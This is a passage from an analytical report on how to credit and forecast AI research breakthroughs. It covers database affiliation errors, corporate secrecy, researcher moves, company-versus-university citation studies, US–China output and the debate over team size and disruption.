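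Errors like these matter most for small organisations. The 82 extra papers doubled OpenAI's total but would have increased Google's by less than 1%. Researchers studying whether small groups are more productive should therefore check the smallest groups' paper counts by hand.

Citation counts also differ between databases. On average, Semantic Scholar recorded about 1.9 times as many citations for a paper as OpenAlex did, but the ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI and only 1.4 for Xerox. It isn't clear which database is more accurate, but switching between them would change the citation gap between new labs and older companies.

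Later reviews suggest the problem is widespread. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, cite an estimate that more than 60% of records in the OpenAlex database lack some or all institutional information. They also describe a test on the École des Ponts, a French engineering school, in which OpenAlex found 93% of the school's publications, but 24% of the documents it returned belonged to other institutions. Borrego and Urbano's own profiles listed 19 incorrect past employers between them. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) reports that OpenAlex covers leading journals well but records affiliations less precisely than Scopus, a commercial rival.

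For a short list of breakthroughs, the best method is to check the affiliations listed on the first version of each paper. These can still point to the wrong organisation if an author changed jobs between doing the work and posting the paper, so major cases may need a check of the authors' employment histories. For larger samples, researchers can extract the affiliations from the papers' PDFs instead of relying on a database's labels.

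### What companies no longer publish

Even readers who check carefully cannot find work that a company never published. In April 2025, the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former scientists and reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. By January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* was describing a wider trend of companies withholding research they might once have shared.

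Even a short embargo can move the credit to someone else. Suppose a lab develops a method in January and holds back the paper until July. If a university group has the same idea independently and posts it in April, the university gets the credit under the usual rule, and the lab's later paper might look like an imitation.

When a lab keeps its advances secret for longer, its research can appear to decline. A lab that makes ten advances a year will seem 75% less productive if it goes from publishing eight of them to publishing two. Dividing the number of published advances by the share published could correct for this, but outsiders rarely know that share. The unpublished advances are also unlikely to be typical, because a company has the strongest reason to hide those that give it the greatest advantage.

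There is good evidence that companies are disclosing less about their models. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they revealed about their models, from the training data to the effects on users. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New scoring criteria and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies clearly withheld information they had disclosed before. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

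Companies may be publishing fewer research papers, but this is less certain. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. They found that the share of experimental papers with an author in industry has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that companies may have become reluctant to publish work close to their products, and that the remaining papers may be more academic. But the conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so the share could have fallen simply because universities' output grew faster.

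Companies may also have changed where they publish. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences declined after 2020. It suggests that companies turned to cheaper and faster outlets such as preprints. Anyone who counts only conference papers, and not preprints, would miss this work and mistake the change of outlet for secrecy or a drop in research.

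### Researchers who change employers

A published paper leaves out much of what its authors learned, such as which versions failed and how to keep a large model stable during training. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Contracts and trade-secret law can stop them from taking code or documents, but not from using their general skills and judgement. Toronto deserves the credit for AlexNet, but its inventors were working for Google within a year or so. Hinton sold Google a start-up from his Toronto lab in 2013 and joined the company with his co-authors, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky.

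Publishing a successful paper makes such a move more likely. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* studied 150,000 computer scientists and compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of joining a top technology firm over the next one to three years by two to six percentage points. Those who moved then published fewer papers.

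In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with similar academics who moved to another academic job. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year relative to those who stayed in academia, and had more than six times as many patents. The two groups had followed similar trends before moving, so the change of sector probably caused much of the difference.

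These results cover moves to firms of every size, so they do not show that large companies reduce publication more than small ones. But after 2017, the rate at which academics under 40 moved to large, long-established firms rose by 46%, while the rate for other firms stayed flat.

Researchers who publish less might be doing as much science as before and keeping it private, or they might have switched to developing products, so the fall in publications doesn't measure how many advances remain hidden. Both probably happen. Either way, a count based on papers will tend to include researchers' university work and miss more of what they do later. Akcigit and colleagues found that by 2019 industry employed 68% of AI researchers but produced only 32% of papers. The average academic therefore published about four and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher.

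Job changes also affect how a forecaster should use an organisation's past credit. According to the references in Cottier and colleagues' study, Noam Shazeer wrote or co-wrote the papers behind nine of Google's 14 innovations. Without those nine, Google would have five, the same number as OpenAI. Shazeer left in 2021 to co-found the start-up Character.AI and returned to Google in 2024. Dario Amodei co-wrote the papers behind three of OpenAI's five innovations, and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021.

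OpenAI should keep the credit for Amodei's work there, because it employed him and his co-authors and paid for their experiments. But a forecast based only on that history would give Anthropic no credit for recruiting him. Forecasters can avoid this by separately recording where each advance took place and where its main authors work now. Adding the two records together would count the same work twice. It is unclear how much of a past success a researcher can repeat elsewhere, since part of it may have depended on colleagues or compute at the old lab.

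### Substitutes for missing papers

When a lab does not publish a method, the best public evidence often comes from other developers. Companies that release open-weight models usually publish technical reports that describe the design and cite earlier work. Readers can check much of the design against the released model files, but the files reveal much less about training.

Such reports are better evidence of who uses a method than of who invented it. If a closed lab had the idea first and an open developer found it independently, the open developer's report may be the earliest public source. The reports also vary in quality. Wan and colleagues gave two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, an average transparency score of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

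Patents help assign credit because they name both the inventors and the company that owns the rights, and companies held 95% of AI patents in Akcigit and colleagues' data. But patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, which is slow for AI. Companies also have good reason not to patent methods they want to keep secret. Even among the researchers who moved to industry, the chance of having any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points, so most of them probably still had none.

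Patent counts are also a poor guide to influence. Cottier and colleagues note that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google, yet none of the 26 innovations came from Tencent. Patents are more useful for checking the date and inventors of a known method than for ranking companies.

Staff moves are faster to observe, since researchers often announce a new job within days. If a method appears at a lab soon after its inventor joins, that is some evidence that the inventor brought it. But current and former Google DeepMind staff told Fortune (2026) that colleagues had left because of large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some also felt that work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, was displacing open-ended research. A wave of departures can therefore show where experienced researchers are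 going, but not whether their new employer has made any advance of its own.

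## Comparing companies with universities

Comparing companies with universities avoids some of the problems of assigning credit, because it doesn't matter whether Google and DeepMind count as one organisation or two. It is also a rough first test of the effect of funding, since companies have far more to spend on compute. But the sectors also differ in the seniority of their researchers, the topics they choose and how much of their work they publish.

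Whether companies or universities lead depends heavily on the measure. Companies build nearly all the leading models. Universities write most of the papers, including most of the very highly cited ones, but company papers get more citations on average.

### How companies came to build most leading models

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced the rise of companies in an article for *Science* in 2023. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a short announcement of the article, gives their central claim, which is that companies increasingly dominate the computing power, datasets and skilled researchers that modern AI research needs. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* sets out their main figures:

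| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired by companies | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks led by companies, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies hired eight times as many AI professors from US computer science departments as they had in 2006. In image recognition, the average company model in 2021 was 29 times as large as the average academic model. Academic demand for graphics chips from Canada's national computing service grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the service could meet only a fifth of it. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

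Some rows of the table are better evidence than others that companies do better research. The count of the largest models mostly reflects budgets, because large models cost more to train. Benchmark results are more informative, since a university with a better method could still set a record. But the 90% figure includes records that companies shared with universities, and a company can set a record by training a familiar design on more compute.

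The trend has continued, with companies working alone producing 92% of the notable models of 2025. Stanford HAI reports that Google made 191 notable models in 2014–2025, while Tsinghua and Stanford, the most productive universities, made 26 each. A model can count as notable on its training cost alone, which favours companies.

The list's classification of teams also hides some university work. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI labels a model a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from companies and at least 30% from universities. Only one of the Transformer's eight authors listed a university affiliation, the University of Toronto, so the Transformer counts as a company model. It would count as a collaboration in studies that require only one author from each.

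### Citations to company and university papers

*Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared about 72,000 AI papers by university authors, 1,500 by company authors and 3,800 by mixed teams, all published from 2012 onwards. Company papers averaged 83.6 citations, mixed papers 70 and university papers about 17.

A few famous papers can distort an average, so Färber and Tampakis also sorted the papers into six classes by citations, scored from 1 for the bottom half to 6 for the top 1%. A random selection of papers would average 1.91, and the university papers scored almost exactly that. Company papers scored 2.34. Mixed papers scored highest, at 2.67, although company papers had more citations on average.

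Most of the gap between the company and university averages came from a few firms. Without Google, the company average fell to 41.3. Without the three companies that produced the most AI research, it fell to 24.3, only seven citations above the university average, compared with 66 when all companies were included.

The gap also depends on a small number of very highly cited papers, which is where one would expect to find breakthroughs. At five major AI conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median paper in each group had five.

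Färber and Tampakis found no such company advantage in electrical engineering, where university papers averaged 8.3 citations and company papers 7.4. The advantage had not always existed in AI either. Papers from 2012 averaged nearly the same number of citations in all groups, and an earlier study by Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel found no significant difference at five AI conferences in 2004–2016. The gap opened in 2013, as deep learning, which trains large neural networks, was taking over the field. It peaked with the papers of 2015, when company papers averaged about 300 citations and university papers 21. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that companies gained because the new methods worked better with more data and compute.

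Missing affiliations seriously weaken the sample. More than half of the author entries had no affiliation in the database, and the researchers could link only about 60% of the AI papers to a known institution. If well-known companies are easier to identify than small ones, the company average is too high.

Liang and colleagues found similar results in conference papers from 1995 to 2020. In 2015, papers by company teams were 74% more likely than papers by university teams to be among the most-cited tenth of that year's papers. The companies' advantage was probably near its peak then, since Färber and Tampakis found that it peaked in 2015.

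Liang and colleagues compared teams with similar h-indexes to check whether company teams do better simply because they hire established researchers. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Company teams were ahead of university teams among the most established tenth of teams, the top half and the bottom quarter. They were also ahead in each of five subfields, from robotics to language processing.

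### Papers that companies paid for

Companies contribute to research by funding work at universities as well as by employing authors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* used the funding acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. It reports that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

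These percentages are less comparable than they appear. They match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, and a group's h-index sets a different threshold for each group:

| Funding | Papers | Highly cited papers | Citations needed | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 570 (12%) | 570 | 86 |
| Other | 25,190 | 893 (4%) | 893 | 44 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 380 (2%) | 380 | 10 |

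An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with public or non-profit funding needed 893. Each threshold is the group's h-index, and the second is higher partly because that group has more papers. An h-index tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so a larger group can have a smaller share of highly cited papers even if its papers are no worse. For example, if 100 papers have an h-index of 10, adding another 100 with the same citation counts might raise it to about 14, and the share would drop from 10% to 7%.

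The medians don't have this problem. The median for industry-funded papers is about twice the median for papers with other funding, not three times, and far above the median for papers that acknowledge no funding.

Even so, funding type explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between individual papers. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 and concludes that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation.

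Acknowledgements also tend to record grants rather than employment. A professor with a Google grant would normally thank Google, so the paper counts as industry-funded, but a team of Google employees may thank nobody, and their paper then counts as unfunded. The study is therefore better evidence about company grants than about company laboratories. It also can't show that the grants caused the citations, because companies may choose researchers who were already doing well.

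### Disruption, novelty and record-setting models

Liang and colleagues also compared the two sectors on the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work without also citing its predecessors. Company papers scored 42% higher on average than university papers. A percentage is a poor way to express this difference, because most scores are close to zero. If the university average were 0.010, for example, the company average would be 0.014, a difference of only 0.004.

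University papers scored higher on atypicality, which measures how rarely other papers combine the same sources. In 2020, the median score for university teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. But the most atypical papers were not the most important. The ten most atypical included a recommender system for crops, a method for predicting hydrological data and a guide to software malpractice for technology companies. The ten most disruptive included the papers on the Transformer, Adam and PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use.

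Important papers can still have unusual sources. When Liang and colleagues ranked papers by a combination of atypicality and citations, the top ten included three well-known advances from university groups: AlexNet; the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial data and a second tries to detect it; and an attention mechanism for translation, which lets a model focus on the relevant words of a sentence. Google researchers later made attention the basis of the Transformer, so one of the best-known company breakthroughs grew out of university research.

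Liang and colleagues found that universities' disadvantage in citations relative to companies persisted as papers aged. Earlier evidence from other fields suggested that novel papers gain recognition late, so a longer citation window might have closed the gap. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may move so fast that researchers never return to a paper they missed at first.

The sectors differ most in the models they produce. In a set of 173 well-known language and vision models, 25 of those from 2022 came from companies and two from universities. Liang and colleagues describe all of these as record-setting, but their paper states the selection rule inconsistently. According to the main text, a model had to meet four conditions, including a record result, but according to the methods section, it had to meet only one of the four. Under the looser rule, some of the 27 models may never have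 set a record.

### What remains after controls

Company teams may be larger and more senior than university teams, and work in subfields where citations are easier to get. Liang and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences at once, to separate these from the effect of the sector. One regression predicted the logarithm of a paper's citations after three years, using 149,303 papers. Another predicted novelty, measured by atypicality, for 204,786 papers. In each, every type of team has a score above or below the overall average:

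| Team | Citations, no controls | Citations, all controls | Novelty, no controls | Novelty, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.263 | 0.156 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Company | 0.038 | 0.014 | −15.6 | −11.5 |
| University | −0.225 | −0.170 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

The controls were team size, the authors' average h-index, the years since they began publishing, the year of the paper and its subfield. If the logarithms are natural, company papers had about 30% more citations than university papers before the controls and 20% more after them. Most of the reduction came from adding team size, because larger teams attract more citations and part of the companies' original advantage reflected the size of their teams.

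Liang and colleagues first write that the advantage of mixed teams "goes away" after controlling for team size and field, but later write that it only shrinks. Their table supports the later statement. Without controls, mixed teams had about 25% more citations than company teams, and with controls they had 15% more. In a second version using citations after five years, they still had about 10% more. The paper does not report the uncertainty of these scores, so the smaller gaps could be partly due to chance.

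Controlling for the authors' seniority reduced the lead of mixed teams over company teams more than any other control. The senior researchers on mixed teams had an average h-index of about 32, compared with 23 for those on company or university teams. Companies and universities may simply tend to work together when both have strong researchers.

Collaboration between companies and universities did not reliably combine their strengths, and the results depended on who led the team. In AI papers, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author usually supervises it. When both came from companies, mixed papers resembled company papers, with many citations and ordinary sources, but when both came from universities, the papers had fewer citations and more unusual sources.

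Universities also still led in novelty after the controls were added, though their lead shrank by about a fifth. Almost all of that reduction came from controlling for subfield. Novelty varied more by subfield than by sector, with a gap of 46 points between robotics and language processing and 21 between universities and companies, so a small lab's papers may be unusual only because it works in an unusual area.

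These regressions don't control for money or compute. The remaining company advantage could therefore come from bigger experiments, better researchers, more publicity or the prestige of the company's name. Färber and Tampakis found that company papers received on average more than twice as much online attention as university papers, so publicity is at least a plausible explanation.

### Why the results fit together

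CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the machine-learning papers of leading US companies and universities. It found that nearly all the major company labs published far fewer papers than universities but attracted significantly more citations. Yet papers by university authors alone had made up a stable majority of the 100 most-cited papers each year since 2010. Most of the top-100 papers with company authors also had university authors.

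This is what one would expect if universities publish many more papers. Färber and Tampakis counted 48 university papers for every company paper, so companies would match universities in the top 100 only if each company paper were 48 times as likely to reach it. Multiplying each group's number of papers by its average citations gives universities about 76% of all citations and companies about 8%. Companies wrote only 2% of the papers, so 8% is a high share for their output, but it is still a small part of the total.

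In Stanford HAI's more recent count, universities again produced more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024. The number by company authors alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. These figures exclude companies' joint work with other sectors, which must account for at least one of the 2024 papers because Google had authors on seven.

The fall happened while companies' share of notable models was growing. Greater secrecy or the growth of university research could explain it, and recent citation counts are still changing. Citations are now a poor guide to what companies are doing. The studies by Liang and colleagues and by Färber and Tampakis mostly cover a period when company labs published more freely.

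The right comparison therefore depends on the forecasting question. The evidence strongly suggests that a company will produce the next leading model. Any given paper from a top company lab is also more likely to introduce the next influential published method than any given university paper, but universities as a group publish far more papers. Unlike Matthew Barnett's catalogue, these studies don't count the methods that leading models adopted, so they offer only indirect evidence about who invents the methods that last.

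### The United States and China

The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30. Universities working alone produced only one worldwide that year, so companies must have built most of the models in both countries.

Research papers are more evenly divided between the United States and China. Authors in the United States contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 46 of the top 100 of 2024, while authors in China contributed to 33 and then 41. Some papers count for both countries. China publishes more AI papers in total, with 18% of the world's output in 2024 compared with 7% for the United States, although the database listed no country for 39% of papers.

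Companies wrote about a quarter of US papers and 18% of Chinese ones. Government institutions wrote another 25% of the Chinese papers, so comparing only companies with universities leaves out a large part of Chinese research.

Companies and universities in China also often write papers together, at least for the two conferences covered by *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*. About 9% of the 20,549 papers had authors from both sectors, and eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers were Chinese. The company lab with the most was Microsoft Research Asia, which is based in China but belongs to a US company, so its work could be counted as either Chinese or American.

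### Whether company dominance narrows research

Some researchers worry that companies are steering the field towards a small set of methods. If so, the companies' success today could make a different kind of breakthrough less likely. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* gives two economic reasons to expect this.

A popular method tends to become cheaper and easier to use. Graphics chips, built for video games, happened to suit deep learning. As more researchers adopted deep learning, developers had more reason to build chips and software for it, which attracted still more researchers. Another method might have been just as promising but lacked the tools. Individual researchers also have little reason to work on a less popular method, because a failure would set back their own work, while the whole field benefits from the variety.

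Companies may strengthen both effects. Deep learning suits firms that already own large datasets and computing systems and have products to improve. The researchers they hire from universities then work on the same methods. Universities that need company data or compute may also choose topics that suit those companies.

The main evidence comes from Joel Klinger and colleagues, who analysed the abstracts of about 100,000 AI preprints. The variety of topics grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to decline from the mid-2010s, even though the number of papers kept rising. Company research covered a narrower range of topics than university research, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of papers and the year. Companies concentrated on computer vision, language and ways to train larger models, and did less work on health or the effects of AI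 on society.

The prestigious universities MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon covered fewer topics than their size would predict, and their research resembled that of companies. They are also among the companies' most frequent partners. Companies may have influenced their research, or the two groups may have independently pursued the most promising methods.

Evidence is mixed on whether company research has become insular. Liang and colleagues found that company teams cite other company teams more than expected, while university teams cite both sectors more evenly. The study of funding acknowledgements found that industry-funded papers favour each other by about two percentage points, but that papers with other funding and papers with none favour their own groups even more. The findings may differ because one study sorted papers by employer and the other by funder.

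A good reply to the worry about narrowing is that concentrating on one approach may be efficient if the alternatives are dead ends. The OECD essay says the evidence can't rule this out. The evidence also doesn't show that companies caused the decline in variety. Deep learning has produced most of the field's major advances since Klinger and colleagues wrote in 2020, which supports the reply, but we can't tell from this what researchers would have found if more of them had worked on something else.

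The argument matters most for forecasting breakthroughs outside the dominant approach. Universities seem more likely to produce these because they still work on a wider range of topics. The famous universities may be the wrong ones to watch, since they work on topics so similar to those of companies. This is only a guess, because no study here tested whether a wider range of topics leads to more breakthroughs.

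## Estimating the effect of size

The size of a research effort can mean the number of authors on a project, people in a research group or staff in a whole organisation. These are easy to confuse, but a large organisation can contain many small teams, so even if small teams are more inventive, small organisations may not be. Google had tens of thousands of employees in 2017, but only eight people wrote the Transformer paper.

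### Small and large project teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) reported the best-known finding about project teams in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a preprint that became a *Nature* article in 2019. They used the disruption index to score 42 million journal papers from 1954–2014, US patents from 2002–2014, and software projects on GitHub.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, with the average percentile rank dropping by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but those papers were rarely highly disruptive.

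Small teams might produce more disruptive work because they attract different people or choose different topics. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, adjusting for subject. About two thirds of the effect remained. They also found that small teams drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. Large teams need steady funding, which may make them more afraid of failure. Small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because reviewers prefer safe proposals.

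The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but computer science and engineering were among the exceptions. The data covered only journals, and many of the most important AI papers appear at conferences. The software results are closer to AI, but 69% of the projects had the highest possible score, so most of them could not be distinguished using the index.

### Criticism of the small-team finding

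Teams grew during the same decades that longer reference lists were lowering disruption scores, so large teams may have looked less disruptive only because more of their papers were recent. When Petersen and colleagues controlled for this, disruption rose slightly with team size, by only 0.09 standard deviations between 2 and 25 authors. They also objected to percentile ranks, which can make tiny differences look large because most scores are close to zero.

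Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, while small teams' work often takes longer to gain recognition. Lin's team reproduced the positive result with a five-year window, but it turned negative with windows of ten years or more. They found the same reversal when they scored one set of 676,831 papers from 2005 over both five and twenty years.

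Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much such choices matter by running every combination of them, which gave 320 statistical models. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 models and significantly more disruptive in 38. They were significantly less disruptive in 58 of the 60 models that Leibel and Bornmann considered most defensible. Those 60 used windows of at least ten years, controlled for citations and compared each author's papers with one another, since inventive people may prefer small teams.

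It was also very small, averaging 0.9% of a standard deviation for each added member, and even the largest estimate was below 2%. At the average rate, a team of ten would score about 0.08 standard deviations below a single author. Petersen and colleagues found a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

### The 2026 dispute

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) went further than earlier critics. Using 47 million papers, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size. But cutting a list from 40 references to ten has a three-in-four chance of removing the paper's most important predecessor, which could make the paper look more disruptive than it was. Huang and Xie call the exercise a diagnostic, not a causal test. Their comparison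 of papers that already had equally long lists is more informative. In that comparison, disruption differed much less between team sizes than between short and long lists.

They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one of its references at a time and averages the results. The mean score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better at picking out papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. A randomly chosen breakthrough outscored a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94–98% of the time, depending on the award or list, compared with 26–79% for the original index.

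Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, argue that the new index favours famous papers whether or not they replaced anything. Suppose N later papers cite a work, *a* of them also cite one of its references, and *b* papers cite the reference but not the work. The score against that reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b).

This score is negative only if more than half of the citing papers also cite the reference. If a paper has 10,000 citations, its score can't be negative for any reference with fewer than 5,000. A famous paper has far more citations than most of its references, so most of its scores must be positive.

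For example, a 1995 paper reported creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium. The work, which earned a share of a Nobel Prize, extended another group's success with rubidium earlier that year. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that scored negative on the original index, 106 scored positive on the new one. Papers by larger teams also tend to receive more citations, so this bias could produce some of the apparent advantage of large teams.

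Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists, drawn from a set of 9.4 million. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were more likely than single authors to write strongly consolidating papers. But this does not prove that small teams write more of the strongly disruptive papers, because large teams could be overrepresented at both extremes.

Prizes are a measure that doesn't depend on either index. Huang and Xie report that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same field and decade. A few huge collaborations can distort this average. One paper with 1,000 authors, for example, would raise the average of 500 papers by about two. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with a strong small-team advantage. Team size probably has too little effect on disruption to be useful in a forecast.

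### Flat and hierarchical teams

How a team divides its work may matter more than how many people it has. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors said who had done what. They classed people who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research as leaders, and people who collected data or gave comments as support. A team's lead ratio is the share of its members who are leaders. A team of ten with three leaders has a ratio of 0.3 and is fairly hierarchical, while a team in which everyone leads has a ratio of 1.

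Teams with higher ratios produced more novel and more disruptive papers. These papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern remained after Xu and colleagues controlled for team size and compared the same people in different teams. If the link is causal, a large lab could become more inventive by giving more people a part in choosing and designing the research, without shrinking its teams.

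The evidence is weaker than the sample of 16.4 million papers suggests, because most papers had no contribution statement and a machine-learning model had to estimate their lead ratios. Where the true ratios were known, the estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with them, so they captured less than half of the variation.

Other studies disagree about whether teams are becoming more hierarchical and whether larger teams are more hierarchical than small ones. Xu and colleagues found that the share of hierarchical teams rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. *Not Just Large* (2026), which used 150,817 papers with contribution statements, found that teams were becoming flatter in every country it covered. It also notes that different definitions of leadership have led to opposite conclusions about innovation. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) measured hierarchy by career age and found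 that larger computer science teams were less hierarchical, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found for science as a whole. It also found a curved relationship between hierarchy and citations, so flatter teams were not always cited more.

The Transformer team was unusually flat. A note in the paper says that all eight authors contributed equally and that the order of their names is random. It credits different people with proposing the central idea, designing parts of the network and writing the code. This fits the theory, but one famous case is only weak evidence for it.

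### Adding people to a research group

A research group usually lasts longer than a project and may work on several at once. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) asked British biologists who led groups how many people worked for them, and compared the answers with the papers each group had published in the previous five years. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 members, including the leader, and 22 papers over that period.

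Larger groups published more, but not in proportion to their size. The relationship was roughly

papers = constant × (group size)^0.57,

so doubling a group's size went with about 48% more papers. A straight line also fitted the data well. It predicted about 10 papers for a leader working alone and 1.9 more for each added member. One leader with ten others would then produce about 29 papers in five years, while two leaders with five others each would produce about 39.

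Cook and colleagues found no sign that each extra member contributed less than the one before. Leaders seemed to contribute more than other members, so output per person fell as groups grew and the leader made up a smaller share of them. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* also found that output rose with group size for most professors. Any decline began only in groups of more than six, which were uncommon.

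Citations per paper hardly changed with group size, which explained only about 2% of the variation in them. Doubling a group's size went with about 9% more citations per paper each year. Larger groups may therefore have more chances to produce an important paper, without each paper being much more likely to be important. It is uncertain whether this holds in AI. An extra biologist can often do more of the laboratory work, while an extra AI researcher may have to share a fixed supply of chips, and coding agents can do some of the work that would once have required another person.

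### Why some small institutes did well

The strongest historical case for small organisations comes from biomedical research. Hollingsworth (2002), in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, drew on case studies of about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He identified major discoveries mainly from scientific prizes, including the Nobel and Lasker. He also included some discoveries that had come close to a Nobel, so that he relied less on the final winners. He credited every organisation where scientists had done work directly tied to a discovery.

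Six organisations stood out: the Institut Pasteur, the University of Cambridge, the California Institute of Technology, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, the Johns Hopkins medical school and Rockefeller University. Rockefeller, a small institution in New York, made more major discoveries than any other organisation, and more than all of Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm and Max Planck institutes combined.

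Hollingsworth thought discoveries came most often where scientists from different fields talked to each other regularly. Large organisations tended to split into specialised departments that each hired their own kind of specialist. They also controlled budgets and research programmes more centrally, and sometimes covered so many fields that researchers could no longer understand one another. Rockefeller began without departments based on academic disciplines. It recruited people with experience of several fields and countries, and it could move quickly into a new area because it had no duty to teach a whole subject.

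His argument is about internal barriers, and size is only a rough guide to them. Cambridge and Harvard were among the six, though neither was small. A large AI lab whose researchers move easily between projects might have the same advantages as Rockefeller, which a small lab with rigid divisions might lack.

The case studies also do not separate size from money. Rockefeller had a generous endowment, so its scientists could spend their time on research. Hollingsworth compared the successful organisations with respected ones that had made few major discoveries, so his comparison was less likely to include obscure small institutes that achieved little. His evidence gives a plausible reason why a small organisation can do well, but it does not show how likely a typical one is to do so.

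### Author lists and staff numbers in AI

Author lists in AI have grown from a few people to thousands:

| Work | Year | Main organisation | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | University of Toronto | 3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | 8 |
| BERT | 2018 | Google | 4 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI | 31 |
| PaLM | 2022 | Google | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | DeepSeek | About 200 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Meta | More than 500 |
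| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Google | More than 3,000 |

The table exaggerates the growth of research teams because its later entries describe whole families of models or finished systems. Their author lists can include people who prepared data, ran the computers or tested safety. Papers that introduce a single method often still have few authors. FlashAttention, from 2022, had five, and Mamba, a 2023 alternative to the Transformer, had two.

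Whole organisations have grown too. Epoch AI records 52 staff at OpenAI in 2016. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reports that OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 employees during 2023, and Anthropic from 85 to 300. Anthropic had about 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*.

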